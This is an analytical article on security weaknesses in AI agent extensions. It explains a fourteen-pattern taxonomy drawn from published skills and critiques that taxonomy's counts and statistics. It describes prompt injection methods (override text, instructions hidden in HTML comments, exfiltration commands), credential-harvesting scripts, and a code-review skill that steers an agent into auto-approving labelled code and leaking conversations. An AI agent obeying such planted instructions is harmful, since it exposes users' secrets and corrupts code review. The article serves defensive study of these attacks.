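# Vulnerability patterns in AI agent extensions: prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation and supply-chain risk

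## What agent extensions are and how security weaknesses are classified

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling web services, and to choose its next step from the results. An agent extension is any third-party add-on that gives an agent new instructions, tools or code. Many extensions contain both text for the model to read and code for a computer to run, and either can do damage. Researchers often sort extension weaknesses into four categories. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user did not intend. Data exfiltration means sending data out of the user's environment without their authorisation. Privilege escalation, in this literature, means access beyond what an extension's stated purpose needs. Supply-chain risk is the risk of harm through an extension's distribution,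 its updates, or the outside code and content it depends on.

Companies opened their models to third parties because a model on its own cannot do things like look up flight schedules or book a seat, according to *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023). Extensions can also supply know-how that a model lacks. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model, Claude, could understand PDF documents but had little ability to fill in a form until an extension supplied the procedure.

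### Plugins, MCP servers and skills

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. To make one, a developer wrote a manifest, a short file containing the plugin's name, a description for people, a separate description for the model, sign-in details and a link to a list of operations the developer's server offered. When a user enabled the travel plugin Kayak, for example, the platform placed the model-facing description and the list of operations in the model's context, the text the model works from. The model used the description to decide whether a request called for Kayak, chose an operation such as flight search, filled in the parameters and turned the reply into an answer. It could call only the listed operations, and the plugin's code ran on the developer's server, not the user's machine. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them. Uptake was low, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills*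 (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the programming expertise that plugins required. OpenAI shut plugins down on 9 April 2024.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, removes most of the work of connecting applications to tools. Without a shared protocol, connecting M applications to N tools can take up to M × N separate integrations. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents through the protocol. It may run on a remote machine, or on the user's machine with the user's privileges. The server declares each tool with a typed list of inputs and a prose description, but the declaration does not cover the files and network addresses the server accesses. A server can also label a tool, for instance as read-only. The protocol's maintainers write in a March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that they decided to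 treat every such label as a hint, untrusted by default.

The November 2025 specification, *Model Context Protocol* (2025), treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the host application to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The protocol cannot enforce this requirement, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) points out in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Some implementations do not support such approvals at all, and an approved server can often change what it does without new approval. The protocol also includes no independent review of servers before users install them, and people typically install servers directly from a source repository.

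Anthropic then introduced agent skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and reference documents. According to Li and colleagues, several dozen agent products have adopted the format, and community marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills. Where a skill's code runs depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation, skills used through the company's programming interface run in a sealed container without network access. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A skill's author has to declare only a name and a description, and the major community marketplaces require no security review. The model receives the author's instructions as ordinary text, the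 same form in which it receives any web page or document that the skill later fetches.

Li and colleagues scored the three mechanisms on nine dimensions. In the table, "mitigated" means that the design itself prevents the exposure, and "partial" means that protection depends on the client program behaving correctly. "Exposed" means that only convention or the user's vigilance prevents the exposure. "Critical" means that the design also worsens the exposure by making it the default, hiding it or giving it elevated authority. The last row uses a simple difficulty scale instead.

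| Dimension | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the instructions | mitigated | partial | exposed |
| Separation of instructions from data | mitigated | partial | critical |
| Declaration of capabilities | mitigated | partial | exposed |
| Scope and duration of trust | mitigated | exposed | critical |
| Where code runs | mitigated | partial to exposed | partial to exposed |
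| Isolation while running | mitigated | partial to exposed | partial to critical |
| Reach of permissions | mitigated | partial to exposed | partial to critical |
| Review before listing | mitigated | exposed | exposed |
| Expertise needed to publish | high | medium | low |

The top four rows follow from each mechanism's specification, so they hold for every product that uses the mechanism. The ranges below them reflect choices made by each product's developers, so a skill that is dangerous in one product may be fairly harmless in another.

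The table shows no weaknesses for plugins, which makes them look safer than they were. Li and colleagues mark MCP down on the form of its instructions because the model reads each tool's prose description, but a plugin's manifest also had a free-text description written for the model. The model also interpreted a plugin's replies, much as it interprets an MCP tool's results. Iqbal and colleagues, who examined 268 plugins in the summer of 2023, called OpenAI's review process "frail" and found signs that the company did not fully enforce its own restrictions. The contrast is sounder on where the code runs, because a plugin's code could not touch the user's files, although its developer could do as they liked with any data the model sent.

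The marks for review also need a qualification, because some channels now vet what they list. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a process in which publishers verify their identity, automated scans check skills and tools, and a review team decides what enters the directory shared by ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI then rescans hosted MCP servers daily. The word "plugin" has also acquired a new meaning. In Agent Plugins 1.0, a specification described in Kirschner's *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (2026), it means a package that can hold skills, MCP server configuration or both. The specification leaves permissions, sandboxing and trust to each client.

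### A harmless skill, step by step

Anthropic's documentation uses a PDF skill as its example. The skill's folder contains SKILL.md, a guide to filling in forms (FORMS.md), a reference file and a script (fill_form.py). SKILL.md opens with a header giving the skill's name, pdf-processing, and a description of what it does (extract text and tables, fill in forms, merge documents) and when to use it. The body, below the header, holds the instructions, such as which software library to use for extracting text. Agent Skills' *Specification* places no restrictions on the body's format.

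An agent may have hundreds of skills installed, and loading them all in full would swamp the model's context. It therefore loads them in stages:

1. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes any request. This costs about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill.
2. When a request matches a description, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md and the body enters the context. The recommended limit is 5,000 tokens.
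3. The agent opens further files, or runs scripts, only when the instructions and the task call for them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract and summarise the text of a PDF. The agent reads SKILL.md, finds that the task involves no form, and follows the extraction instructions without opening FORMS.md. If the task had involved a form, the agent would have read FORMS.md and could have run the script. The model would then have received only the script's output, such as "Validation passed", and none of its source code. Anthropic's reasons for this are that the source uses no tokens and ordinary code behaves the same way every time. However, the model cannot detect when a script does something other than what SKILL.md describes. Anthropic advises authors to make clear whether a script is meant to be run or read. An agent can read a script before running it, but normally does not.

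The first stage also matters for security because the model receives the author's description of a skill as soon as the user installs it, even if no task ever calls for the skill, and chooses among skills based on these descriptions.

The header may also carry optional fields, but agents don't have to follow them. One of them, allowed-tools, lists tools that the skill may use without further approval, and the specification labels it experimental. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field while Anthropic's own kit for building agents ignores it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the structure of a skill with a "permissions" field, which the official format does not have. A user deciding whether to install a skill therefore has no reliable statement of which files it will read or which addresses it will contact. This contributes to the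 consent gap, the difference between what users believe they approve and what the extension can do.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents

A weakness is a type of flaw, such as passing unchecked input to a command line. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw in a particular product. An attack is an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, and an incident is an event that harms real systems or data. In one case from the NSA's guidance, MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers under development, accepted unverified inputs, which an attacker could use to run code remotely. Accepting unverified input is a weakness found in many kinds of software. In MCP Inspector it was a vulnerability, which the developers fixed in version 0.14.1. A researcher who exploits an old version in a laboratory has carried out an attack, and the same exploit used successfully against a company's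 developer causes an incident.

Writers on extensions do not always follow these definitions. Li and colleagues count among their seven "documented security incidents" a ransomware skill that researchers built as a demonstration. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" even more broadly, to cover three things that their scanner, a program that inspects skills for suspected weaknesses, could not reliably tell apart. The first is code built to do harm, such as malware that steals credentials. The second is careless code that someone else could exploit, such as a script that always installs the newest version of a dependency. The third is a pattern that could enable harm whatever the author intended, such as overly broad file access. A count of vulnerable skills in this sense can therefore include skills that are not malicious.

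A marketplace should remove a malicious skill and check its author's other listings, whereas a careless author usually just needs a bug report. Ambiguous cases are harder, since the same behaviour can be a skill's whole purpose or an abuse of it. A backup skill, for example, has to read many files and send them somewhere. Whether that is a problem depends on what the user was told and where the files go, and the code alone may not show either. Iqbal and colleagues called their findings about plugins "risks" because bugs, poor practice or the platform's own limits could explain them as well as malice could. If an attacker takes over an honest developer's account and alters a skill, the skill becomes malicious even though its original author is a victim.

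### The standard catalogues

Studies of extensions lean on several reference works from general software security, which classify different things and do not substitute for one another.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, classifies types of security weakness and gives each a number. CWE-78, for instance, covers flaws that let outside input reach an operating system's command line without proper neutralisation. The NSA lists it with CWE-77, CWE-94 and CWE-95 as the usual categories for flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code through MCP.

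Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual disclosed vulnerabilities. The MCP Inspector flaw, for example, is CVE-2025-49596. This number identifies the flaw, and analysts usually add a CWE number to classify it. CVE suits products that have versions and a maintainer who can issue a fix. It is a poor fit for a skill written as malware, because there is nothing to patch.

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, which classifies what attackers do, based on observed intrusions. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as credential access or exfiltration. One tactic is privilege escalation, which means gaining higher permissions on a system. Liu and colleagues' category of the same name also includes access beyond a skill's stated purpose, so figures for the two are not comparable.

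The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community, publishes separate top-ten lists of risks for applications built on language models, agentic applications and agent skills. The lists help organisations set priorities, but they are awkward to use for counting because their entries mix weaknesses, attacks and management failures. Both Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues connect the consent gap with the OWASP entry "Identity and Privilege Abuse".

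### What makes a taxonomy useful

A taxonomy needs definitions clear enough that two people would put the same case in the same category. Li and colleagues divide threats to skills into seven categories and nineteen scenarios. They define each scenario by the route of the attack rather than its result, so a technique that serves two purposes appears only once.

Researchers can test whether definitions work by having two people, or a person and a program, label the same cases independently. Raw agreement overstates success, because some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

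κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When Liu and colleagues sorted skills by purpose, their keyword program matched the human labels in 89.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.86, which implies chance agreement of about 23%. With two equally common categories, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.78. Labels with a high kappa can still be wrong, because two labellers who follow the same faulty rule will agree perfectly.

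Broad coverage, by contrast, requires including cases that nobody has yet labelled. Iqbal and colleagues started from known attacks on web, mobile and connected-device platforms and listed the ways users, plugins and the platform could attack one another. They then revised the list against real plugins, adding attacks they had missed and correcting those that proved infeasible. Combining reasoning with observed cases can cover attacks that nobody has yet tried while limiting speculation. Li and colleagues also include some threats inferred only from the design of skills, but mark them as such.

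The categories should also help people decide what to fix. Li and colleagues record for each scenario whether a remedy is available now, needs a change to the specification or remains an open problem. Marketplaces can already act against skills whose names imitate popular ones. Closing the consent gap would require changing the specification. They see no ready remedy for hostile instructions written directly into SKILL.md, because distinguishing them from legitimate instructions requires knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and a short description does not specify that precisely enough.

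## How fourteen patterns were drawn from 31,132 published skills

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues sorted the weaknesses of published skills into fourteen patterns, grouped under prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation and supply-chain risk. NVIDIA's scanner, *SkillSpector*, reuses all fourteen codes with the same names and severity ratings. ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, uses the scanner's findings in its review of each skill, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Decisions that Liu's team made while reading a few hundred skills in late 2025 therefore affect how ClawHub rates the skills it lists.

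### Collecting the skills

The team collected skills in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced the format, from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both index skills that authors keep in public code repositories. The crawler could page through all of skills.rest, but on skillsmp.com it had to search for each letter and digit and combine the results. It collected 27,365 skills from skills.rest and 15,082 from skillsmp.com, 42,447 in all.

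When both sites listed the same repository, the researchers kept the entry with the fuller metadata. They removed exact copies, skills not written in English, and skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, which were mostly placeholders. They also removed skills whose repositories no longer existed, leaving 31,132 skills.

Missing repositories account for 7,353 of the 11,315 removals. The researchers acknowledge that platforms and users probably delete malicious skills sooner than harmless ones. The remaining collection therefore likely has a smaller share of malicious skills than what people could install over the preceding two months. The taxonomy could undercount some patterns and miss others entirely, since the team had little chance of seeing a kind of attack if its skills were deleted within days.

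The number of scripts fell from 54,980 to 3,574, a much steeper drop than for skills. About two-thirds of the removed scripts were duplicates that appeared in several skills, and most of the rest were standard templates. The paper gives 3,574 as both the number of scripts and the number of skills that bundle scripts. Both can be right only if each of those skills has exactly one script. If the team kept a single copy of each shared script, some skills that came with code may have been counted as "instructions only", which would affect any comparison between the two groups.

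### From four categories to fourteen patterns

The researchers chose the four categories before looking at any skills, taking them from OWASP's top ten for language-model applications and from MITRE's ATT&CK. Established categories make the results easier to relate to other security work, but some weaknesses may not fit any of the four.

The fourteen patterns came from open coding, a qualitative research method in which researchers read the material without a fixed list of labels, name the features they notice, and revise the names as new cases turn up. According to the paper's method section, the team did this with 500 skills. The abstract says that the taxonomy derives from 8,126 vulnerable skills, but that is the number the finished scanner later flagged among the 31,132. The scanner could not have flagged anything until the patterns existed, so the method section's account must be the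 right one.

After settling on the patterns, the team tuned the rules of its scanner, SkillScan, on 300 other skills, reserving 100 of them for adjusting the scanner's language-model checks. It then tested SkillScan on 200 skills collected in the final week. The three samples did not overlap.

The researchers kept the development and test skills separate because a rule always looks good on the cases that inspired it. Suppose they write a rule to match five skills that send data to an unfamiliar address. If they test it on those same skills, it will catch all five, however badly it performs on others. Definitions can also drift as people stretch them to cover awkward cases they have already seen. The two researchers who labelled the 200 test skills therefore worked from the frozen definitions and could not see the 500 development skills or SkillScan's verdicts.

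The development and test samples were probably not fully independent. The duplicate filter removed only exact copies, and the average author had listed about eight skills, so skills that one person built from the same template could easily have landed in both samples. That would make the test somewhat easier.

A more serious limit is that the test can't detect missing patterns, because it measures how well people and the scanner recognise the weaknesses already on the list. A pattern that occurs in one skill per thousand would be absent from a random sample of 500 about 61% of the time. Prompt injection may have been almost too rare for a sample of this size. SkillScan later found it in 0.7% of the full collection, and at that rate 500 skills would contain only three or four cases, very few from which to derive four patterns. The true rate may be higher, since scanners easily miss manipulation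 in ordinary prose, and the team may have picked the 500 to include more such cases.

NVIDIA expanded SkillSpector to 64 patterns in 16 categories, though its *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 68 in 17. Many of the additions just divide dangerous code more finely. Others cover weaknesses that the fourteen patterns do not name, such as packages whose names imitate popular ones and content that tampers with an agent's stored memory.

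### How well the labellers agreed

The two labellers had experience in penetration testing, which is attacking systems with the owner's permission to find flaws. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each of the 200 test skills and recorded whether it was vulnerable, which of the four categories applied, and the evidence. Before any discussion, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 on whether a skill was vulnerable and 0.79 on its category. They disagreed about 34 skills, mostly because the code could be either a legitimate feature or an attack, and settled these cases with a third researcher.

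A kappa of 0.83 is consistent with 34 disagreements only if many of them were about a skill's category alone, not whether it was vulnerable. The final labels marked 63 of the 200 skills as vulnerable, so two people would agree by chance about 57% of the time. At that rate, a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to raw agreement of about 93%, or roughly 15 disagreements about whether a skill was vulnerable. If all 34 had been about that question, kappa would have been only about 0.61.

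Neither kappa measures agreement on the fourteen patterns, because the labellers recorded only the broader categories. The nearest evidence comes from a later study by a partly overlapping team, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which two people assigned 632 weaknesses to a revised list of patterns with a kappa of 0.91. But the same two people had written the definitions, and they worked only with skills already confirmed as malicious, which removed most of the ambiguous cases that had divided the earlier labellers. No one has tested whether two outsiders would apply the original fourteen definitions the same way.

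### The fourteen patterns

The counts in the table come from a further sample of 1,218 skills. The team deliberately oversampled skills with scripts and rarer weaknesses, so the counts do not show how common each pattern is. One skill can match several patterns, so the counts add up to 875, although 471 skills had at least one weakness.

| Code | Category | Pattern | What it covers | Severity | Skills in sample |
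|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Prompt injection | Instruction override | Text that openly tells the model to ignore the user's or the system's constraints | High | 23 |
| P2 | Prompt injection | Hidden instructions | Harmful instructions in comments, formatting or invisible characters | High | 31 |
| P3 | Prompt injection | Exfiltration commands | Text that tells the agent to send material from its context to an outside party | High | 18 |
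| P4 | Prompt injection | Behaviour manipulation | Subtler wording that steers the agent's decisions, such as its choice of tools | Medium | 26 |
| E1 | Data exfiltration | External transmission | Code that sends data to an outside address written into the script | Medium | 89 |
| E2 | Data exfiltration | Environment variable harvesting | Code that collects secrets from environment variables, the named values an operating system passes to programs | High | 127 |
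| E3 | Data exfiltration | File system enumeration | Code that searches folders for sensitive files, such as login keys | Medium | 68 |
| E4 | Data exfiltration | Context leakage | Code that sends the agent's conversation to an outside service | High | 28 |
| PE1 | Privilege escalation | Excessive permissions | Requests for more access than the stated function needs | Low | 94 |
| PE2 | Privilege escalation | Sudo/root execution | Use of administrator rights without clear justification | Medium | 41 |
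| PE3 | Privilege escalation | Credential access | Code that reads login tokens, keys or password stores | High | 52 |
| SC1 | Supply-chain risk | Unpinned dependencies | Reliance on outside packages without fixing which version to install | Low | 156 |
| SC2 | Supply-chain risk | External script fetching | Code downloaded from outside and run immediately | High | 67 |
| SC3 | Supply-chain risk | Obfuscated code | Code disguised so that readers cannot tell what it does | High | 55 |

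The prompt injection patterns all concern text that the model reads, but they classify it by different criteria. P1 and P4 differ in how openly the text is meant to steer the model, while P2 concerns concealment and P3 concerns the aim. An instruction in a comment to send the conversation elsewhere therefore matches both P2 and P3. P4 is the hardest to apply because every skill exists to influence the agent's decisions. An instruction to prefer one charting library over another is ordinarily legitimate. It becomes suspect if the skill's author has a hidden financial interest in that library, which the skill's text may not reveal.

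Data exfiltration covers much of the same harm when code causes it. P3 and E4 both describe a conversation leaving the user's environment, but in P3 the agent sends it by following instructions in the text, while in E4 a script sends it. The distinction matters to a defender because a code analyser can detect E4 but is unlikely to detect P3.

Only E1 and E4 necessarily involve sending anything. E3 covers a search for sensitive files. The paper describes E2 in one place as collecting secrets and in another as collecting and transmitting them. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that SkillSpector's version of this category includes collecting secrets and inspecting sensitive folders as well as outbound transfers, while the category of the same name in another scanner, Caterpillar, focuses on outbound transfers. A "data exfiltration" finding under the fourteen-pattern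 scheme may therefore mean only that a script looked for sensitive data.

In the privilege escalation category, PE2 comes closest to the classical meaning of the term, although a user with administrator rights may be happy for an installer to use them. PE1 compares the access a skill requests with its stated purpose. The paper's example is a skill for fixing code style that requests the entire file system, unrestricted web access and several ways of running programs. The skill requests this access through a "permissions" field, which the official skill format does not have, so PE1 is better evidence of what an author asked for than of what the skill can access.

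The supply-chain patterns concern code that can change or arrive after a user has looked at the skill. With SC1, the next installation may pull in a newer and possibly compromised version of a package. With SC2, whoever controls the remote address can change the code that runs. SC3 fits this group less well because its code is already in the folder at installation, disguised to avoid inspection much like the hidden text in P2. Liu, Chen and colleagues later moved SC3 and P2 into a group for evading defences.

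The untidiness comes partly from the four categories. Gao and colleagues point out that "supply chain" describes how a risk gets in, "prompt injection" describes how someone influences the model, and "data exfiltration" describes what an attacker wants. A single attack can have all three properties. The researchers allow for this by letting a skill carry several labels, so the categories are better read as a checklist than as mutually exclusive classes.

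The paper's code examples also show that the patterns cover a lot of ordinary programming. The examples attributed to real skills illustrate E1, PE2, PE3, SC1 and SC2, and honest developers could have written all of them. The E1 example is a monitoring script that sends alerts and the computer's name to an address taken from its settings. It does not fit the table's definition of E1, which specifies an address written into the code. The researchers wrote the more sinister examples, which show hidden instructions, harvested keys and disguised code, themselves to avoid publishing working attacks, so the use of invented examples does not show that real cases were lacking. But a reader who pictures them while looking at the counts will get a darker impression than the real examples justify.

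### Severity

The team gave each pattern a fixed severity. High patterns strongly suggest malice or create an immediate risk of exploitation. Medium patterns could come from carelessness or an attack, and Low patterns usually reflect poor security habits. A skill takes the highest rating among its patterns, so a skill with unpinned dependencies (Low) and disguised code (High) is rated High.

Two researchers set the ratings independently and agreed on 13 of the 14 patterns, differing only on E3. The paper reports 100% agreement, but that figure describes the ratings after the two had resolved their difference, so it doesn't show how closely their independent ratings matched. The paper also says that neither researcher had seen any skills at that point, which is hard to reconcile with patterns drawn from reading 500 skills, unless other team members had done the reading.

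Fixed severity ratings help in a survey of this size because, once the scanner has identified the patterns, nobody has to judge severity skill by skill, and another team can reproduce the result. However, they ignore context. The paper's SC2 example is instructions for installing a tool that runs GitHub's automated workflows on a developer's own machine. The instructions download the project's installation script and run it with administrator rights. This is risky, because anyone who takes over that script takes over the machine, but many honest projects recommend it. The example is still rated High, which the paper defines as "likely malicious".

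The definition of High combines how dangerous a pattern is with how malicious its author appears, but a pattern can be dangerous without its author meaning harm. The team manually reviewed the 87 skills it considered most risky and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. The other 64 did dangerous things that could also have had an innocent explanation. A High rating is a reasonable basis for choosing which skills to review first, but a poor estimate of the author's intentions.

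Taking only the highest rating also ignores how findings accumulate. SkillSpector keeps the pattern ratings but adds 25 points for each High finding, 10 for each Medium and 5 for each Low, then multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill has executable scripts. A skill whose script harvests environment variables (E2, High) and sends data to an outside address (E1, Medium) is rated High under Liu and colleagues' rule. With one finding of each kind, SkillSpector's formula gives it (25 + 10) × 1.3 = 45.5 out of 100, which is in the "caution" band, below "do not install". That seems too lenient for two findings that together describe credential theft, although further findings would raise the score.

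In their later study, Liu, Chen and colleagues rated the severity of each instance separately, and judged 81.8% of the script-fetching cases critical but only 5.0% of the behaviour-manipulation cases. Rating each instance takes much more human work, which was feasible for 157 malicious skills but would not have been for 31,132.

### Secrets in variables and secrets in files

The most debatable boundary in the taxonomy concerns credentials. Programs usually get passwords and access keys from environment variables or files in the user's home folder. Liu and colleagues classify collecting secrets from environment variables as data exfiltration (E2), but reading credential files as privilege escalation (PE3).

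The researchers say they separated data exfiltration from privilege escalation by what an attacker gains, and that the two call for different defences. Defenders might respond to exfiltration by monitoring outbound traffic, and to privilege escalation by restricting which files a skill may open. The researchers concede that the distinction involves "judgment calls", because an Amazon cloud key gives a thief similar powers whether it came from a variable or a file. They write that others could reasonably count all credential access as exfiltration, or sort cases by how sensitive the data is.

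The concession weakens the first half of the argument, because if the attacker gains much the same thing in both cases, that gain cannot distinguish them. The point about defences is stronger, since blocking access to a folder does not protect a key held in a variable. But an attacker who reads a key from a file usually still has to send it somewhere, so watching outgoing traffic helps with both. The team also applied the principle inconsistently. E3, which covers searching the disk for credential files, is classed as exfiltration, although restricting file access is the obvious defence. A script that looks for a login key and then opens it therefore falls under exfiltration for the first step and the other category for the second.

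One of the paper's real code examples is a short function that looks for an access token in a file and, if the file isn't there, takes the same token from an environment variable. The first step matches PE3 and the fallback matches the broader description of E2, though both serve the same purpose. The function may well just be signing in to a service the user asked it to use.

In the sample of 1,218 skills, moving PE3 from privilege escalation to exfiltration would raise exfiltration matches from 312 to 364 and lower privilege escalation matches from 187 to 135. A separate category for credentials, made up of E2 and PE3, would have 179 matches, nearly as many as privilege escalation has now. Neither change would affect the number of skills with at least one weakness, since each skill is counted once regardless of category. The severity figures would also stay the same, because both patterns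 are rated High.

Later studies defined these categories differently. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) classifies a case as exfiltration only if data has a way out, and as privilege escalation only if it involves authority, so merely reading a secret would fall under neither. Liu, Chen and colleagues put both E2 and PE3 in a group called credential access, which is probably where they fit best. They kept the style of the original codes but changed what some of them mean. In their list, SC1 is command injection and E4 is network scanning, so counts for either code cannot be compared between the two studies.

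### Three anonymised cases

The paper describes three skills in more detail, without naming them. The researchers picked them from the 87 riskiest skills, each of which had a High rating, a confidence of at least 0.8 from the scanner's final stage, and weaknesses in at least two categories. They wanted cases that differed from one another, had real users and were easy to explain. They say that these skills are not typical and that most flagged skills have more ordinary problems, such as unpinned dependencies. They reviewed each case by hand and reported it to the marketplaces. The descriptions cover what the skills were built to do but do not identify any victims.

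The cloud backup skill had 2,847 downloads and was advertised as "seamless". When a user asked for a routine backup, its Python script collected environment variables that looked like access keys, the user's credentials for the version-control program Git, and configuration files for SSH, which is used to log in to remote machines. The script sent them to a fixed address disguised as a backup service. An attacker could use them to enter the user's accounts and change the code in their repositories, and the changed code might then reach other people.

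Any backup skill reads files and sends them somewhere, so only the choice of files and their destination show that this one is malicious. The paper labels the case E1 and E2. Under the team's own boundary rule, it should also be labeled PE3 if the stolen Git credentials were stored in a file, as they often are. PE3 would explain how the skill met the two-category requirement, since E1 and E2 both belong to data exfiltration. The other two cases likewise have labels from only one category, so the published labels evidently cover only the main category of each case.

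The code review assistant had 312 stars on GitHub. Its SKILL.md contained instructions inside HTML comments, which are hidden when a browser displays the formatted page but remain in the text that the model receives. The instructions directed the agent to approve any code that carried a certain label and to periodically send its conversations to an outside "analytics" address. The paper classifies the case as P2 and P3.

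Developers who used this skill would leak their private code and discussions. It could also harm anyone who relied on the software they were reviewing, since an attacker who knew the label could get malicious code past the review. The published labels describe the leak well enough. The automatic approval may be more damaging than the leak, but the closest pattern is P4, behaviour manipulation, which is rated only Medium and which the paper does not list for this case.

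The third skill managed software packages for Python and Node.js projects and had 5,124 downloads from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It left its own dependencies unpinned (SC1), which exposed it to dependency confusion, where an installer fetches an attacker's public package because it has the same name as a private one. It also fetched configuration scripts from a remote server each time it ran (SC2), and it contained disguised code (SC3) that inserted commands into the packages it managed, to run after installation.

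The unpinned dependencies and remote scripts could be carelessness, but disguised code that alters other people's packages is much harder to explain innocently. The harm could spread through those packages to projects whose developers never installed the skill. The taxonomy has no pattern for this tampering, so someone reading only the labels would learn from SC3 that the code was disguised, but not that it altered other software.

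## How common the fourteen patterns are, and how far to trust the counts

SkillScan flagged 8,126 of the 31,132 skills (26.1%) when Liu and colleagues ran it on the full collection. Data exfiltration was the most common category and prompt injection by far the least common. A skill can fall into several categories, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Category | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
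|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 4,133 | 13.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 3,671 | 11.8% |
| Supply-chain risk | 2,296 | 7.4% |
| Prompt injection | 209 | 0.7% |
| Any category | 8,126 | 26.1% |

The highest rating was High for 1,619 skills (5.2%), Medium for 2,522 (8.1%) and Low for 3,985 (12.8%). The 5.2% is not a malware rate; in their later study, Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%).

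Only two patterns, unpinned dependencies and excessive permissions, are rated Low. At least 1,689 of the skills with only Low-rated patterns must have been flagged for excessive permissions alone, because only 2,296 skills had a supply-chain weakness of any kind. Those 1,689 are a fifth of all flagged skills, but the researchers usually mention the dependencies when they describe the Low-only group.

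The researchers also report that 3,594 flagged skills, or 44.2%, have weaknesses in two or more categories. This cannot be right, because the four category counts in their table add up to 10,309, only 2,183 more than the number of flagged skills. Each skill in more than one category adds at least one to that excess, so at most 2,183 flagged skills (26.9%) can have weaknesses in two or more.

The strongest link they report is that 81% of skills with a supply-chain weakness also have an exfiltration weakness. Code that downloads a script looks much like code that sends data out, so they checked whether the link was an artefact by looking at two groups separately. The exfiltration rate was 59.0% among skills whose only supply-chain weakness was unpinned dependencies, and 42.7% among skills that fetch scripts. Because both rates are below 81%, the overall figure is possible only if more than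 half of the supply-chain skills contained disguised code instead, yet disguised code was the rarest of the three patterns in their sample of 1,218. Weaknesses may well cluster, but these figures do not establish how strongly.

### How SkillScan reaches a verdict

SkillScan works in three steps:

1. Pattern rules search SKILL.md and any scripts for suspicious text, such as commands that use administrator rights or code that reads environment variables. The rules are deliberately broad.
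2. Text classifiers from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, look for things like embedded passwords, invisible characters and manipulative wording.
3. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads every skill that either of the first two steps picked out. It gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The first two steps flagged 12,847 skills, about 41% of the collection. The rules alone flagged 11,575, the classifiers alone flagged 1,144, and both flagged 128. The researchers interpret the small overlap as a sign that the tools complement each other. It could also mean that the classifiers mostly raise false alarms, and the researchers do not report how many of the 1,144 remained after the third step.

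A confidence of 0.6 is enough for the model to confirm a weakness, but overruling a pattern rule takes 0.8, which favours keeping doubtful cases. Another 1,203 skills fell into an uncertain band, and the team left them out of the 26.1%. Reviewers checked 50 of these, judged 22 vulnerable and 19 not, and could not agree on the other nine. Counting the whole band as vulnerable would raise the total to about 30%.

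The third step removes many false alarms but also discards some real cases. On hand-labelled skills, the rules alone had 71.4% precision and 91.2% recall, while the full pipeline had 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall. Verdicts also vary slightly, with 94.5% agreement across three identical runs and 91.0% across three differently worded prompts.

### Accuracy and the Rogan–Gladen correction

The accuracy figures come from the 200 validation skills. SkillScan flagged 60 skills as vulnerable, and 52 of those were correct, so its precision was 52/60, or 86.7%. The labellers had found 63 vulnerable skills, so its recall was 52/63, or 82.5%. It correctly cleared 129 of the 137 other skills, a specificity of 94.2%.

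The researchers report margins of error of ±4.7 points for precision and ±5.3 for recall. These are too narrow because the researchers calculated both from all 200 skills, when they should have used 60 for precision and 63 for recall. With those sample sizes, the 95% intervals are about 76% to 93% for precision and 71% to 90% for recall.

An imperfect scanner can overstate or understate how common something is, depending on whether its false alarms outnumber its misses. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, adjusts for both. Let π be the true share of vulnerable skills, Se the scanner's recall (which epidemiologists call sensitivity) and Sp its specificity. The share that the scanner flags, P, is made up of the vulnerable skills it catches and the other skills it flags by mistake:

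P = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (P + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) ≈ 0.265

At this rate, 265 of 1,000 skills would be vulnerable. SkillScan would detect about 219 of them and miss 46, and it would wrongly flag about 43 of the other 735. The misses and false alarms almost cancel out, so the corrected figure barely differs from the raw one.

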